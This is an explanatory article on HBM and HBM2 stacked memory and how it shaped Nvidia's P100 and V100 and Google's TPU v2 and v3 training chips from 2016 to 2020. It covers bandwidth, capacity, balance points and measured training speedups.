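# HBM2 memory and the first deep-learning training chips, 2016 to 2020

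## Why training chips needed faster memory, and what stacked memory offered by 2015

High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) is a kind of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, in which several memory chips are stacked right beside the processor, inside the same package. JEDEC, the trade body that sets standards for memory chips, published the standard for the second generation, HBM2, in January 2016. Between 2016 and 2018, Nvidia and Google both released chips for training neural networks that relied on HBM2. Those chips also had new arithmetic units and faster links to one another, so it takes some care to tell how much of their speed came from the memory.

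### What training keeps in memory

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer typically multiplies its input by a large table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple function to each resulting number. Training is the search for good weights. It runs on accelerators, which are processors with far more arithmetic units than a general-purpose CPU. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD first designed to draw images. Google designs its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

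Training repeats a cycle of three steps. In the forward pass, the accelerator runs a batch of examples through the layers and measures the error, which is how far the outputs are from the correct answers. In the backward pass, it goes through the layers in reverse order and calculates how a change in each weight would change the error. In the weight update, it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Inference, the use of a trained network, needs only the forward pass.

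During inference, a chip can discard a layer's output once later layers have read it, and what remains often fits in the small, fast memory on the chip. During training, the backward pass needs those outputs again, so the chip has to keep most of them, for every example in the batch, until it gets back to the layer that produced them. Many update rules also store one or two running averages for each weight. According to Google's engineers, this temporary storage can be up to ten times the size of the weights. The chip has to write much of it to DRAM and read it back, so training requires memory with both high capacity and high bandwidth, the rate at which data can be read and written.

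### Arithmetic intensity and the balance point

How much the bandwidth matters depends on how much calculation a program gets out of each byte it moves. That ratio, operations divided by bytes moved to or from memory, is the program's arithmetic intensity. The chip has a matching ratio, its balance point: peak operations per second divided by peak bandwidth. As NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* explains, a chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the pace. It follows that

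attainable speed = the smaller of (peak compute) and (peak bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

Below the balance point, extra arithmetic units do nothing and extra bandwidth turns directly into speed. Above it the reverse holds.

Different parts of a single network have very different intensities. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices of 16-bit (2-byte) numbers produces n² results, each of which takes n multiplications and about n additions, for a total of about 2n³ operations. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, so it moves at least 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes. The intensity is therefore at most 2n³ / 6n² = n/3 operations per byte, which is about 340 for n = 1,024 and grows with n.

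The simple function at the end of a layer commonly just replaces negative numbers with zero. For each number, the chip reads 2 bytes, does one operation and writes 2 bytes, so the intensity is 0.25 operations per byte, however large the layer. Adding the outputs of two layers has an even lower intensity, which NVIDIA's *Tensor Core Performance* lists as 0.166, because the chip reads two numbers for each one it writes.

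Intensity also depends on batch size. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, NVIDIA gives an intensity of 315 with a batch of 512 examples and only 1 with a single example, because the chip must fetch the same weights for one example as for 512. These are best-case figures, since real programs often read the same number from memory more than once, which lowers their intensity.

### A chip short of bandwidth

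Google's first TPU, an inference chip that went into the company's data centres in 2015, hit this limit. It could perform up to 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but its memory was DDR3, a standard kind of DRAM, with a bandwidth of 34 GB/s. In *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) measured the chip on six applications that represented 95% of its workload. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six, and those four kinds of work took up about 90% of Google's deployed TPUs.

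The chip's balance point was about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps per byte of weights, or 2,700 operations by the count used above. One of the four applications ran in batches of 200, so each one-byte weight was used in 200 of these steps. At 34 GB/s, the rule allows at most 13.6 trillion operations per second. The chip reached 12.3 trillion, about 13% of its peak. Across the four applications, the matrix unit spent between 44% and 62% of its cycles waiting for weights.

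Jouppi and colleagues also modelled the same chip with GDDR5, the memory used in graphics cards, which would have raised the bandwidth more than fivefold. Average speed, weighted by how much Google used each application, rose by a factor of 3.9, or 3.2 when they included the time spent exchanging data with the host computer. Raising the clock rate by half without changing the memory had almost no effect. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) write that Google put HBM into the next TPU because of this memory bandwidth bottleneck.

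The first TPU is limited evidence about training, though, because training can use larger batches than a service with users waiting for an answer, and 34 GB/s was low even for 2015. Nvidia's K80 card, a common choice among researchers that year, carried two GPUs. Each had 160 GB/s of GDDR5 bandwidth for 2.8 trillion operations per second in the configuration that Google ran, which gives a balance point of only about 18 operations per byte. Training mostly used 32-bit numbers then, which halves the intensities worked out above, but multiplying matrices a few hundred numbers wide could still, in principle, run at full speed. The element-by-element steps, at one operation per eight bytes, could reach only 20 billion operations per second, less than 1% of the peak.

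On the GPUs of 2015, memory mainly slowed the steps between the big multiplications, but it was falling further behind arithmetic. Ma and Patterson (2026) calculate in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. By 2022, a GPU therefore had to do almost five times as many operations per byte fetched from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, so memory limited more of a network's work.

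### Why GDDR5 was hard to push further

The bandwidth of a memory interface is the number of data wires multiplied by the data rate per pin, which is the number of bits each wire carries per second. GDDR5 used few wires at very high rates. One chip had 32 data wires running at up to 7 Gb/s each, for a total of up to 28 GB/s (Tran, 2015, *Advanced Packaging Memory Solutions Targeting High Performance Applications*). A high-end graphics card had a dozen or more of these chips around its GPU.

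Running memory faster took more power. Smith (2015), in *AMD Dives Deep On High Bandwidth Memory*, explains that GDDR5 already used much of its energy to distribute and maintain its fast clock signals. AMD's Radeon R9 290X card instead used more wires at a lower speed, 512 of them at 5 Gb/s each, but AMD estimated that the memory still drew 15 to 20% of the card's 250 watts. More wires also took up more board space. One gigabyte of GDDR5, in the chips that card used, covered 672 mm², and the GPU and its memory together occupied an area of 110 by 90 mm. With 512 wires, the board and the solder connections under the GPU were already close to their limits.

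### Many slow wires

HBM uses many slow data wires instead of GDDR5's fewer, faster ones. AMD and the Korean memory maker Hynix, now SK hynix, announced their joint work on it in 2011, and JEDEC adopted the first standard, JESD235, in October 2013. In the first generation, HBM1, each wire ran at only 1 Gb/s, a seventh of GDDR5's top rate, but a single stack had 1,024 of them. A circuit board has no room for several thousand such wires around one processor, so HBM routes them through silicon.

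Kim and Kim (2014), in *HBM*, describe SK hynix's memory stack, which has four DRAM dies (bare chips) on top of a fifth die, called the base die. Through-silicon vias (TSVs) connect the dies. These electrical connections pass vertically through each chip, so signals to and from the top die travel through the dies below it. The base die operates the memory above it and handles communication with the processor.

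The wires run sideways from the base die through an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries wiring but no logic. Solder bumps only 55 micrometres apart join the stack to the interposer, and the processor sits a short distance away on the same interposer. Chipmaking tools can draw much finer wires on silicon than a board maker can on a board. AMD's Joe Macri told PC Perspective (*High Bandwidth Memory*, 2015) that the company's first interposer was about 100 micrometres thick, thin enough to flop like a sheet of paper. Putting the memory directly on top of the processor would have shortened the wires further, but a large GPU gives off too much heat for that.

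Since 8 bits make a byte, the peak bandwidth of one stack is

bandwidth in GB/s = 1,024 × data rate per pin in Gb/s ÷ 8.

At 1 Gb/s this gives 128 GB/s, as much as four and a half GDDR5 chips.

Programs never quite reach peak bandwidth, and HBM's designers also worked to narrow that gap. The stack divides its 1,024 wires into eight channels of 128, each with its own commands and part of the memory, so a delay in one channel doesn't hold up the others. DRAM cells also lose their charge and need constant rewriting, called refresh. O'Connor (2014) estimates in *Highlights of the High-Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Standard* that refresh can take up 5 to 10% of the potential bandwidth, because an ordinary DRAM chip has to close all its banks (sections of cells) to do it. HBM can refresh one bank while reading and writing the others.

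Short, slow wires also need less energy per bit, though published estimates of the saving vary. O'Connor, a researcher at Nvidia, gives 6 to 7 picojoules per bit for HBM against 18 to 22 for GDDR5. Smith reports AMD's figures as over 35 GB/s per watt for HBM against 10.66 for GDDR5, which work out at under 3.6 and about 11.7 picojoules per bit. The absolute values differ by nearly a factor of two between the two companies, but the ratio of GDDR5 to HBM is close to three in both. Kim and Kim give a smaller figure from SK hynix, a saving of 42% for the input and output circuits. All of these are estimates from companies that were making the memory or planning to use it. It seems safe to assume that the saving was large, but its exact size is uncertain.

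The drawback was price, because an interposer is in effect a very large, partly finished chip. Even made on old 65-nanometre equipment, it cost far more than a patch of circuit board. Smith therefore expected HBM to appear first in expensive graphics cards.

### HBM1 as sold

SK hynix was the only company that made HBM1 commercially, according to *JEDEC Publishes HBM2 Specification as Samsung Begins Mass Production of Chips* (Shilov, 2016). Each stack held four 2-gigabit dies, for a total of 1 GB. AMD put four stacks around its Fiji GPU, which it sold from 2015 in its Radeon R9 Fury and Nano cards. A later server card, the FirePro S9300 x2, had two GPUs, each with 512 GB/s of memory bandwidth. TOP500's *Next Generation 3D Memory in the Works* counts it among the early uses of stacked memory for scientific computing and deep learning.

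The table compares the fastest Fiji card with two GDDR5 cards, using figures from Smith and Shilov. The bandwidths are peak rates, and the power figures are estimates.

| Card | Memory | Data wires | Data rate per pin | Peak bandwidth | Capacity | Memory power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Radeon R9 290X | GDDR5 | 512 | 5 Gb/s | 320 GB/s | 4 GB | 30 W |
| Nvidia GeForce GTX Titan X | GDDR5 | 384 | 7 Gb/s | 336 GB/s | 12 GB | 31.5 W |
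| AMD Radeon R9 Fury X | HBM1 | 4,096 | 1 Gb/s | 512 GB/s | 4 GB | 14.6 W |

Fiji had about 50% more memory bandwidth than the Titan X and used half the memory power, but it had a third of the capacity. Capacity was HBM1's main limit, due more to SK hynix's product than to the standard. JESD235 allowed stacks of 1 to 32 GB, and SK hynix's stacks held the minimum, 1 GB. O'Connor had given 2 GB, from four 4-gigabit dies, as an example of what to expect in the near term.

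In early 2016, 4 GB of memory was still enough for games but tight for training. A network with 100 million weights, the size of the largest of Google's six applications, needs 0.4 GB to store them as 32-bit numbers. If temporary storage takes ten times that, the total is 4.4 GB, which is too much for a Fiji card but fits easily on a Titan X. A smaller batch would shrink the stored outputs, but the chip would also do less computation with each weight it fetches. This lowers the program's arithmetic intensity, so it needs more bandwidth to run at the same speed.

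## 2016: the HBM2 standard, Samsung's first stacks and Nvidia's Tesla P100

On 12 January 2016, JEDEC (2016) announced JESD235A, the revised memory standard known in the industry as HBM2. It covers stacks of up to 8 GB, twice the total memory limit of AMD's earlier Fiji cards, and each stack has a peak bandwidth of 256 GB/s. Samsung began mass-producing HBM2 a week later, and in April Nvidia unveiled the Tesla P100, the first GPU accelerator to use it.

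### What JESD235A kept and changed

HBM2 kept most of HBM1's interface. A stack still has 1,024 data wires in eight independent channels and still runs at 1.2 volts. The solder bumps underneath also have the same spacing, so the interposer's wiring did not become more complex, as Shilov points out. Each wire can carry 2 Gb/s, twice the rate of SK hynix's HBM1, so a stack's peak bandwidth is 1,024 × 2 ÷ 8 = 256 GB/s.

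Speeds did double in products, but it is less clear how much of that doubling was new in the standard. Shilov gives 1 Gb/s as the limit of the 2013 standard, but O'Connor's 2014 slides on that standard already show a range of 1 to 2 Gb/s. The list of changes at the end of JESD235A, JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), mentions new timing tables for example speeds of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.0 Gb/s, but no higher limit. The list also leaves out changes to individual values, so it doesn't show whether the limit changed.

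Capacity grew more, because each HBM2 die can hold 8 gigabits, up from 2 in HBM1. Stacks of two, four or eight dies hold 2, 4 or 8 GB. The 2013 standard nominally allowed up to 32 GB, and JESD235A repeats that range. But a memory controller, the part of the processor that operates the memory, needs a defined way to address every cell. JESD235A adds one for 8 GB stacks but not for larger ones, so 8 GB was the practical limit.

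### Pseudo channels

The revision also introduced pseudo channels, which help programs get closer to the peak bandwidth. Each bank in a DRAM chip is a grid of cells. To read data, the controller first opens a row, which copies the row's contents into a buffer, and then reads pieces of the row from the buffer. It has to close that row before it can open another in the same bank.

In the original arrangement, which JEDEC calls legacy mode, a row holds 2,048 bytes and the shortest read returns 32 bytes. The controller must wait a minimum interval between opening one row and the next, even if they are in different banks of the channel. This wait barely slows a program that reads long runs of neighbouring data, because each row supplies 64 reads. But a program that jumps around in memory may use only 32 bytes of each row, and the data wires then sit idle while the controller waits to open more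 rows.

Pseudo-channel mode splits each 128-wire channel into two halves of 64 wires. Each half has its own banks, with rows of 1,024 bytes, but the two share a clock and a set of command wires. One bit in each command selects which half carries it out. A read still delivers 32 bytes, but over 64 wires this takes four steps instead of two, or two clock cycles instead of one. In the second cycle, the controller can send a read command to the other half. By alternating between the halves, it can keep all 128 wires busy, so the peak bandwidth stays the same.

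Pseudo channels help because the waiting times apply to each half of the channel separately. Suppose the controller must wait 4 nanoseconds between opening two rows, and a program needs only 32 bytes from each. In legacy mode, the channel delivers 32 bytes every 4 nanoseconds, or 8 GB/s out of a possible 32. With pseudo channels, each half delivers 8 GB/s, for a total of 16. Opening a row also involves half as many cells, which should save energy.

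That example is close to the best case. SK hynix expected the new mode to raise effective bandwidth, but Shilov cautioned that the gain would depend on how well designers built their memory controllers. Training mostly reads and writes large blocks of neighbouring numbers, so it probably gained less than programs that access scattered data.

Shilov also wrote that HBM2 chips could run in legacy mode if a designer preferred it. According to JEDEC, the manufacturer fixes the mode when it designs the stack, and each stack supports either legacy or pseudo-channel mode, not both. JEDEC defines the 8 GB configurations, the largest, only for pseudo-channel mode. James (2025) reports that HBM4, the standard of April 2025, still divides every channel into two pseudo-channels.

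### Broken wires and hot chips

A package with four stacks has 4,096 data wires on its interposer, and one bad joint could ruin the whole package. JESD235A therefore added lane repair, which steers signals around a broken wire. Each group of 16 data wires has one spare. If the wire for signal 3 fails, the stack and the processor both shift signal 3 and every later signal in the group over by one wire, so the last signal uses the spare.

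A second method needs no spare and can replace one broken wire in each group of eight. It uses the wire normally reserved for data bus inversion, a technique that limits how many wires switch at once. The repaired group loses that function, and JEDEC warns of more electrical noise around it. The wires that carry commands also have spares, but the clock wires don't. A soft repair is lost when the stack resets or loses power, while a hard repair is permanent because it blows fuses inside the stack.

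Heat is a problem for stacked memory because DRAM cells lose their charge faster when they are hot, and the stack sits beside a large GPU. HBM1 already had a temperature sensor that the controller could read. In HBM2, three wires indicate how often the stack needs refreshing, based on the temperature of its hottest die. The interval between refresh commands is normally 3.9 microseconds, and the code on these wires can lengthen it to four times that or shorten it to a quarter.

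A separate wire carries an emergency signal. It switches on when any die in the stack passes a temperature that the manufacturer sets somewhat below the point of permanent damage. The signal stays on until the stack loses power. JEDEC made it mandatory for all stacks of 4 GB or more.

### More capacity per square millimetre, but less bandwidth

SK hynix's HBM2 stack also had 2.3 times the area of its HBM1 stack. Shilov reports that the HBM1 stack measured 5.48 by 7.29 mm and the HBM2 stack 7.75 by 11.87 mm. The table uses these footprints and each generation's rated speed.

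| | HBM1, four dies | HBM2, four dies | HBM2, eight dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data wires | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Data rate per pin | 1 Gb/s | 2 Gb/s | 2 Gb/s |
| Peak bandwidth | 128 GB/s | 256 GB/s | 256 GB/s |
| Capacity per die | 2 Gb | 8 Gb | 8 Gb |
| Capacity per stack | 1 GB | 4 GB | 8 GB |
| SK hynix's footprint | 39.94 mm² | 91.99 mm² | 91.99 mm² |
| Peak bandwidth per mm² | 3.2 GB/s | 2.8 GB/s | 2.8 GB/s |
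| Capacity per 100 mm² | 2.5 GB | 4.3 GB | 8.7 GB |

An HBM2 stack had twice the bandwidth of an HBM1 stack but more than twice the area, so bandwidth per square millimetre fell by about 13%. Reaching 512 GB/s took four HBM1 stacks, with a total area of 160 mm², or two HBM2 stacks, with 184 mm². Both were far smaller than the equivalent GDDR5, which supplied 0.12 GB/s per square millimetre of board on AMD's R9 290X.

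The stacks have to fit along the edges of the processor as well as within the available area. Peak bandwidth per millimetre of a stack's long side rose from 17.6 GB/s in HBM1 to 21.6 GB/s in HBM2, but the main gain was capacity. With the same number of dies, an HBM2 stack held four times as much as an HBM1 stack, and with eight dies it held eight times as much.

### Samsung's 4 GB stack

Samsung (2016) announced mass production of HBM2 on 19 January. Its first product was a 4 GB stack, with four 8-gigabit dies on top of a buffer die, Samsung's name for the base die. Samsung made the memory dies on its 20-nanometre process. Each had over 5,000 TSVs, more than 36 times as many as a DDR4 die of the same capacity. The company planned to add an 8 GB stack later that year.

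Samsung rated the stack at 256 GB/s and compared it with the fastest GDDR5 chip then in production, which ran at 9 Gb/s per wire and reached 36 GB/s. The stack had about seven times the bandwidth, mostly because it combined four memory dies while the GDDR5 chip had one. Each HBM2 die provided 64 GB/s, 1.8 times as much as the GDDR5 die.

The stack also supported error-correcting code (ECC), which protects data when a stray particle or an electrical fault flips a bit. Under JEDEC's standard, the stack and the processor handle ECC together, although Samsung describes it as embedded in the memory. For every 128 bits of data, the processor calculates 16 check bits, and the stack stores them in extra cells. When the processor reads the data back, it uses the check bits to find and correct errors.

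The ECC check bits travel over wires that otherwise tell the memory which bytes to leave unchanged during a write. O'Connor explains that a system never needs both functions at once, so ECC required no additional data wires. ECC was already an option in the 2013 standard. The check bits need extra cells equal to 12.5% of the usable capacity, so a 4 GB stack with ECC contains about 4.5 GB of cells.

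### Four stacks on the Tesla P100

Nvidia's P100 combined four of these 4 GB stacks, for a total of 16 GB, with a large new GPU called GP100, which measured 610 mm² and had 15.3 billion transistors. Two memory controllers served each stack, and the eight controllers together handled 4,096 data wires.

The memory ran well below the standard's top speed. In its white paper on the chip, NVIDIA gives 180 GB/s per stack, or 720 GB/s in total, while the data sheet of October 2016 from NVIDIA (2016) lists 732 GB/s. Reversing the bandwidth formula gives the data rate:

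732 GB/s × 8 ÷ 4,096 wires = 1.43 Gb/s per wire.

The P100's memory speed of 1.43 Gb/s is 71% of the 2 Gb/s in Samsung's announcement and is below 1.6 Gb/s, the middle of JEDEC's three example speeds. At 2 Gb/s, the same four stacks would have had a peak bandwidth of 1,024 GB/s. The lower speed also makes HBM2 compare less favourably with HBM1 on bandwidth per unit area. At 1.43 Gb/s, a stack with SK hynix's footprint supplies only 2.0 GB/s per square millimetre, against 3.2 for HBM1.

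Nvidia also sold the P100 as a plug-in card in two versions. One had 16 GB of memory and 732 GB/s of bandwidth, and NVIDIA (2016) lists the other with 12 GB and 549 GB/s. The smaller version's capacity and bandwidth are both exactly three quarters of the larger one's, as they would be with three working stacks instead of four, because each HBM stack supplies both.

ECC was a clearer improvement. GDDR5 can detect errors on the wires between memory and processor, but it has no extra cells for check bits. Nvidia's older K40 accelerator therefore had to keep them in ordinary memory, where they took up 6.25% of the capacity, or 750 MB of the card's 12 GB. Reading and writing them also used 12 to 15% of the bandwidth on typical workloads. On the P100, ECC could stay on all the time without reducing capacity or bandwidth.

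Estimates of the energy saving again varied by company. In their talk *Pascal GPU with NVLink*, Nvidia engineers Danskin and Foley (2016) said the P100's memory had three times the bandwidth of GDDR5 for the same power. Samsung had promised twice the bandwidth per watt of GDDR5. Neither company published measurements with its figure, and they may have used different GDDR5 chips for comparison.

### How the parts came together

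In their August 2016 talk at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, Danskin and Foley also explained how to assemble such a package. The process was CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate), from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

A fault found late wastes everything already in the package, so the GPU and the four stacks had to pass their tests before assembly. If each of the five had a one-in-twenty chance of being faulty, nearly a quarter of packages assembled without those tests would contain at least one bad part. The interposer received only a visual inspection, with no electrical test, but it is a much simpler part, and lane repair could rescue some packages with a bad connection.

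The next difficulty was that a finished interposer is thin enough to warp, which makes it hard to join thousands of tiny solder bumps to it. In CoWoS, TSMC attaches the five parts while the interposer is still thick, then grinds it down. The thinned assembly goes onto a package base that measures 55 mm on each side and has a stiff core that expands little when heated.

Shilov had thought that HBM2's taller stacks, at about 0.7 mm against 0.49 mm for HBM1, might force designers to add a metal heat spreader to even out the heights. Nvidia instead started with an extra-thick top die in each stack and ground it level with the GPU, so that one flat heat sink could touch the GPU and all four stacks. A metal ring around the edge, used in place of a lid, kept the package stiff.

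With the memory inside the package, the whole P100 module measured 140 by 78 mm, 37% of the area of a K40 board. Server makers could therefore fit more accelerators into one machine.

### More bandwidth than the M40, but less memory

The P100's predecessor for deep learning was the Tesla M40, which used GDDR5. In a technical overview, NVIDIA says the P100's 720 GB/s is three times the bandwidth of the M40 and K40. According to a footnote, this comparison has ECC turned on, which slows only the older cards. If ECC reduced the M40's bandwidth by as much as it reduced the K40's, the ratio without ECC would be about 2.6. Three times is a fair figure for a data centre that needs error correction, but part of the gain comes from HBM2's extra cells for error correction rather than its faster interface.

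Arithmetic speed rose less, from 6.84 to 10.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Danskin and Foley calculate that the P100 had 1.5 times as much memory bandwidth per operation as before. Its balance point was about 14.5 operations per byte with 32-bit numbers. The P100 could also process 16-bit numbers twice as fast, which raised the balance point to 29, but each number took up half as many bytes.

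The P100's drawback was its capacity of 16 GB, compared with up to 24 GB on the M40. ECC would reduce the M40's capacity to 22.5 GB if it took the same share as on the K40, still well above the P100's. A board maker can add GDDR5 capacity by using larger chips or more of them, but the P100 had room for only four HBM2 stacks. The standard allowed eight-die stacks, which would have given the P100 32 GB, but in January Samsung had only just started making the four-die version. The first HBM1 products had also fallen short of what their standard allowed.

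Programmers could make up for some of the P100's smaller memory by storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The P100's 16 GB holds 8 billion 16-bit numbers, while the 24 GB M40 holds 6 billion 32-bit numbers. But according to NVIDIA's overview, most training in 2016 still used 32-bit numbers. A network that needed 20 GB in that format would fit on the 24 GB M40 but not on a P100.

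## 2017 to 2020: Tesla V100, TPU v2 and v3, and what HBM2 contributed to training

Google's TPU v2 and Nvidia's Tesla V100 followed the P100 in 2017, and TPU v3 came a year later. All four chips used HBM2. The table gives their peak rates. The GPU figures are from NVIDIA (2017), except the P100's 16-bit speed, which is from *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018). The TPU figures are from Jouppi and colleagues' 2026 retrospective.

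| | Tesla P100 | Tesla V100 | TPU v2 | TPU v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2016 | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 |
| Capacity | 16 GB | 16 GB, later 32 GB | 16 GiB | 32 GiB |
| Peak bandwidth | 732 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 21 trillion | 125 trillion | 46 trillion | 123 trillion |
| Balance point (operations per byte) | 29 | 139 | 66 | 137 |

### Arithmetic outran the memory

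From the P100 to the V100, peak 16-bit arithmetic speed rose sixfold and peak memory bandwidth rose 23%. The increase in arithmetic speed came from new circuits called Tensor Cores. In each clock cycle, a Tensor Core multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third matrix, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, or 128 operations. The V100 has 640 Tensor Cores and runs at up to 1.53 GHz, so its peak is 640 × 128 × 1.53 billion, or 125 trillion operations per second.

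The higher balance point made the V100 harder to use fully. Multiplying n-by-n matrices of 16-bit numbers involves at most n/3 operations per byte, so the matrices had to be at least 87 numbers wide to reach a P100's peak speed and 417 wide to reach a V100's. The simple function at the end of a layer performs 0.25 operations per byte, so it could reach only 225 billion operations per second on the V100, or 0.2% of the chip's peak.

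Suppose a training step on the P100 spends 80 milliseconds on large matrix multiplications and 20 on work limited by memory bandwidth. At peak rates, the V100 would cut the multiplications to about 13 milliseconds but the memory-limited work only to 16. The whole step would run 3.4 times faster, and memory-limited work would take up more than half of the remaining time.

### Measured bandwidth rose more than the peak

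The V100's memory bandwidth improved on the P100's by more than the peak figures suggest. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Volta GPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking*, Jia, Maggioni and colleagues (2018) tested plug-in card versions of the two GPUs with a program that copies one array in memory to another. The P100 reached 510 GB/s, or 70% of its peak, and the V100 reached 750 GB/s, or 83%. Measured bandwidth rose by 47%, about twice the increase in peak bandwidth.

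This agrees well with Nvidia's claim that the V100 delivered 1.5 times the P100's bandwidth, which the company credits to a new generation of Samsung's HBM2 and a new memory controller. Nvidia also said many workloads used more than 95% of the peak, well above what Jia and colleagues found. Copying an array is a demanding test, though, because the data wires must keep switching between reading and writing. The units are also in some doubt, because Jia and colleagues label all their figures GiB/s, including peaks that Nvidia gives in GB/s. If the label is right for the measurements, the two shares become 75% and 89%.

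In the same test, three GPUs with GDDR5 reached between 78% and 84% of their peak bandwidth. The P100, the first HBM2 accelerator, reached a smaller share of its peak than any of them, so comparing peak bandwidths somewhat overstates its advantage over GDDR5.

### Google designs a training chip around HBM

Google began planning TPU v2 in late 2014, while its first TPU was still in fabrication. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, recalls that the team had realised a lack of training capacity was holding back new models. Because the schedule was tight and others thought a training chip would be too complicated to build, the team decided to invent only what it had to.

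*Google's Training Chips Revealed*, a 2020 talk by Norrie, Patil and colleagues, presents TPU v2 as a series of changes to the first TPU. In the first TPU, the DRAM fed weights directly into the matrix unit. The designers instead connected the DRAM to a general on-chip memory, which the matrix unit shares with a programmable unit for the other steps of training. They then replaced the DDR3 with HBM, which at 700 GB/s gave TPU v2 about 20 times the first TPU's memory bandwidth.

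Using HBM bandwidth well depended on software. TPU v2 has two cores, each with 16 MiB of on-chip memory, and the arithmetic units work only on data held there. A separate circuit copies data between HBM and the on-chip memory while the core calculates. When the circuit finishes a transfer, it sets a flag, and the program can wait for that flag before using the data.

Google's compiler, XLA, can schedule each transfer in advance because a training program repeats the same operations on arrays whose sizes are known before it runs. For example, the chip can fetch the next layer's weights while the matrix unit works on the current layer. GPUs handle memory delays mostly in hardware, by keeping recently used data in caches and switching to other work when one group of calculations has to wait.

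Google's accounts differ on how many HBM2 stacks TPU v2 had. Jouppi and colleagues list two in a table and four in their text. Two can't be right, because two JESD235A stacks peak at 2 × 256 = 512 GB/s, which is less than even the 600 GB/s that Google first disclosed, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2017*. The chip also has thirty-two 128-bit memory channels, and each stack supplies eight, which implies four stacks.

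If TPU v2 used four stacks, each wire would need to carry 1.37 Gb/s to reach 700 GB/s, slightly less than on the P100. Each stack would hold 4 GB, like Samsung's first HBM2 product. TPU v3 doubled the total memory to 32 GiB. Jouppi attributes this to twice the capacity per stack, which is also consistent with four stacks in both chips.

### TPU v3 as a test of what set the pace

TPU v3 was a modest revision of TPU v2, so comparing them helps to show which resources limited training. According to The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team*, Google kept the same 16-nanometre technology, doubled the number of matrix units, raised the clock from 700 to 940 MHz and ran the memory interface about 30% faster. Peak compute rose to 2.7 times that of TPU v2, while memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips rose to roughly 1.35 times.

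A program limited only by the matrix units should run 2.7 times faster on TPU v3 than on TPU v2, and one limited only by the chip's other resources should run 1.35 times faster. Google ran five benchmarks from MLPerf, an industry set of training tests, and six of its own production programs. Norrie and colleagues report average speedups of 1.82 for the benchmarks and 1.78 for the production programs. One production program had a speedup of only 1.4, and the rest had speedups between 1.6 and 2.3.

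A simple model turns these speedups into shares of time. Let f be the fraction of TPU v2's running time that depends on the slower-growing resources, and assume that the rest depends on the matrix units:

speedup = 1 ÷ (f/1.35 + (1 − f)/2.7) = 2.7 ÷ (1 + f).

A speedup of 1.8 gives f = 0.5, so a typical program spent half its time on the slower-growing resources. The program that sped up least spent 93% of its time on them, and the one that sped up most spent 17%. But the model can't isolate the effect of memory, because bandwidth, clock rate and link speed all grew by about the same factor. It also assumes that transfers and calculation never overlap, and it leaves out the doubled memory capacity.

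Wang, Wei and Brooks (2019), in *Benchmarking TPU, GPU, and CPU Platforms for Deep Learning*, came closer to separating these effects. They generated thousands of networks of different shapes and sizes, ran them on both chips, and sorted the operations by arithmetic intensity. Compute-bound matrix multiplications ran 2.3 times faster on TPU v3, while most other operations that were memory-bound ran 1.5 times faster.

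Memory-limited matrix multiplications ran up to three times faster on TPU v3 than on TPU v2, a larger gain than the increase in either compute or bandwidth. TPU v3's larger memory had room for twice the batch size, so the chip did twice as much calculation with each weight it fetched. Bandwidth also rose by a factor of 1.5, and the two gains multiply to three. For these operations, extra capacity helped more than extra bandwidth. The factor of 1.5 is higher than Google's figure of about 1.3, probably in part because it is calculated from the older figure of 600 GB/s for TPU v2. The corresponding estimate for TPU v3 is 900 GB/s per chip, which matches the figure Google later published.

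Wang and colleagues also measured how TPU v2 spent its time. Memory limited most of the image networks they generated, but it had a smaller effect on two well-known networks. Memory-limited operations took 13% of the time for ResNet-50, which classifies images, and 20% for Transformer, which translates text. Both shares are far below the half that the simple model gives for a typical program. If the two networks are representative, much of that half came from the clock rate, the links, or matrix units that the work couldn't fill.

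These shares allow a rough estimate of how much HBM2 sped up training. Nvidia's Titan X card had 336 GB/s of GDDR5 bandwidth, a little less than half of TPU v2's. With that memory, TPU v2 would have taken about twice as long on memory-limited operations, so ResNet-50 would have needed about 14% more time and Transformer about 20% more. The actual slowdown would have been larger, because memory would also have limited some matrix multiplications. Networks that were already memory-limited throughout would have run at about half speed.

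### Speed from software, number formats and links

XLA also reduced the need for bandwidth through operation fusion, which combines several steps into one. Without fusion, a matrix multiplication writes each 2-byte result to HBM, and the next step reads it, applies a simple function and writes it back, for a total of 6 bytes per result. With fusion, the chip applies the function before writing the result to HBM, so it moves only 2 bytes. On TPU v2, Google's engineers measured speedups of 1.8 to 6.3 times from fusion, which shows that memory traffic had taken up much of the running time. Even the smallest of these speedups is larger than the bandwidth gain from TPU v2 to v3.

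Number formats made a large difference too. Compared with 32-bit inputs, 16-bit inputs halve memory traffic and give the V100 eight times the peak speed in matrix multiplication. On the five MLPerf benchmarks, which used 16-bit multiplication, the V100 averaged 1.9 times the speed of TPU v2. On Google's production programs it averaged only 0.4 times the speed of TPU v2, mainly because those programs still used 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs. The two tests ran different programs, so number format may not explain the whole gap, but the V100's memory was the same in both.

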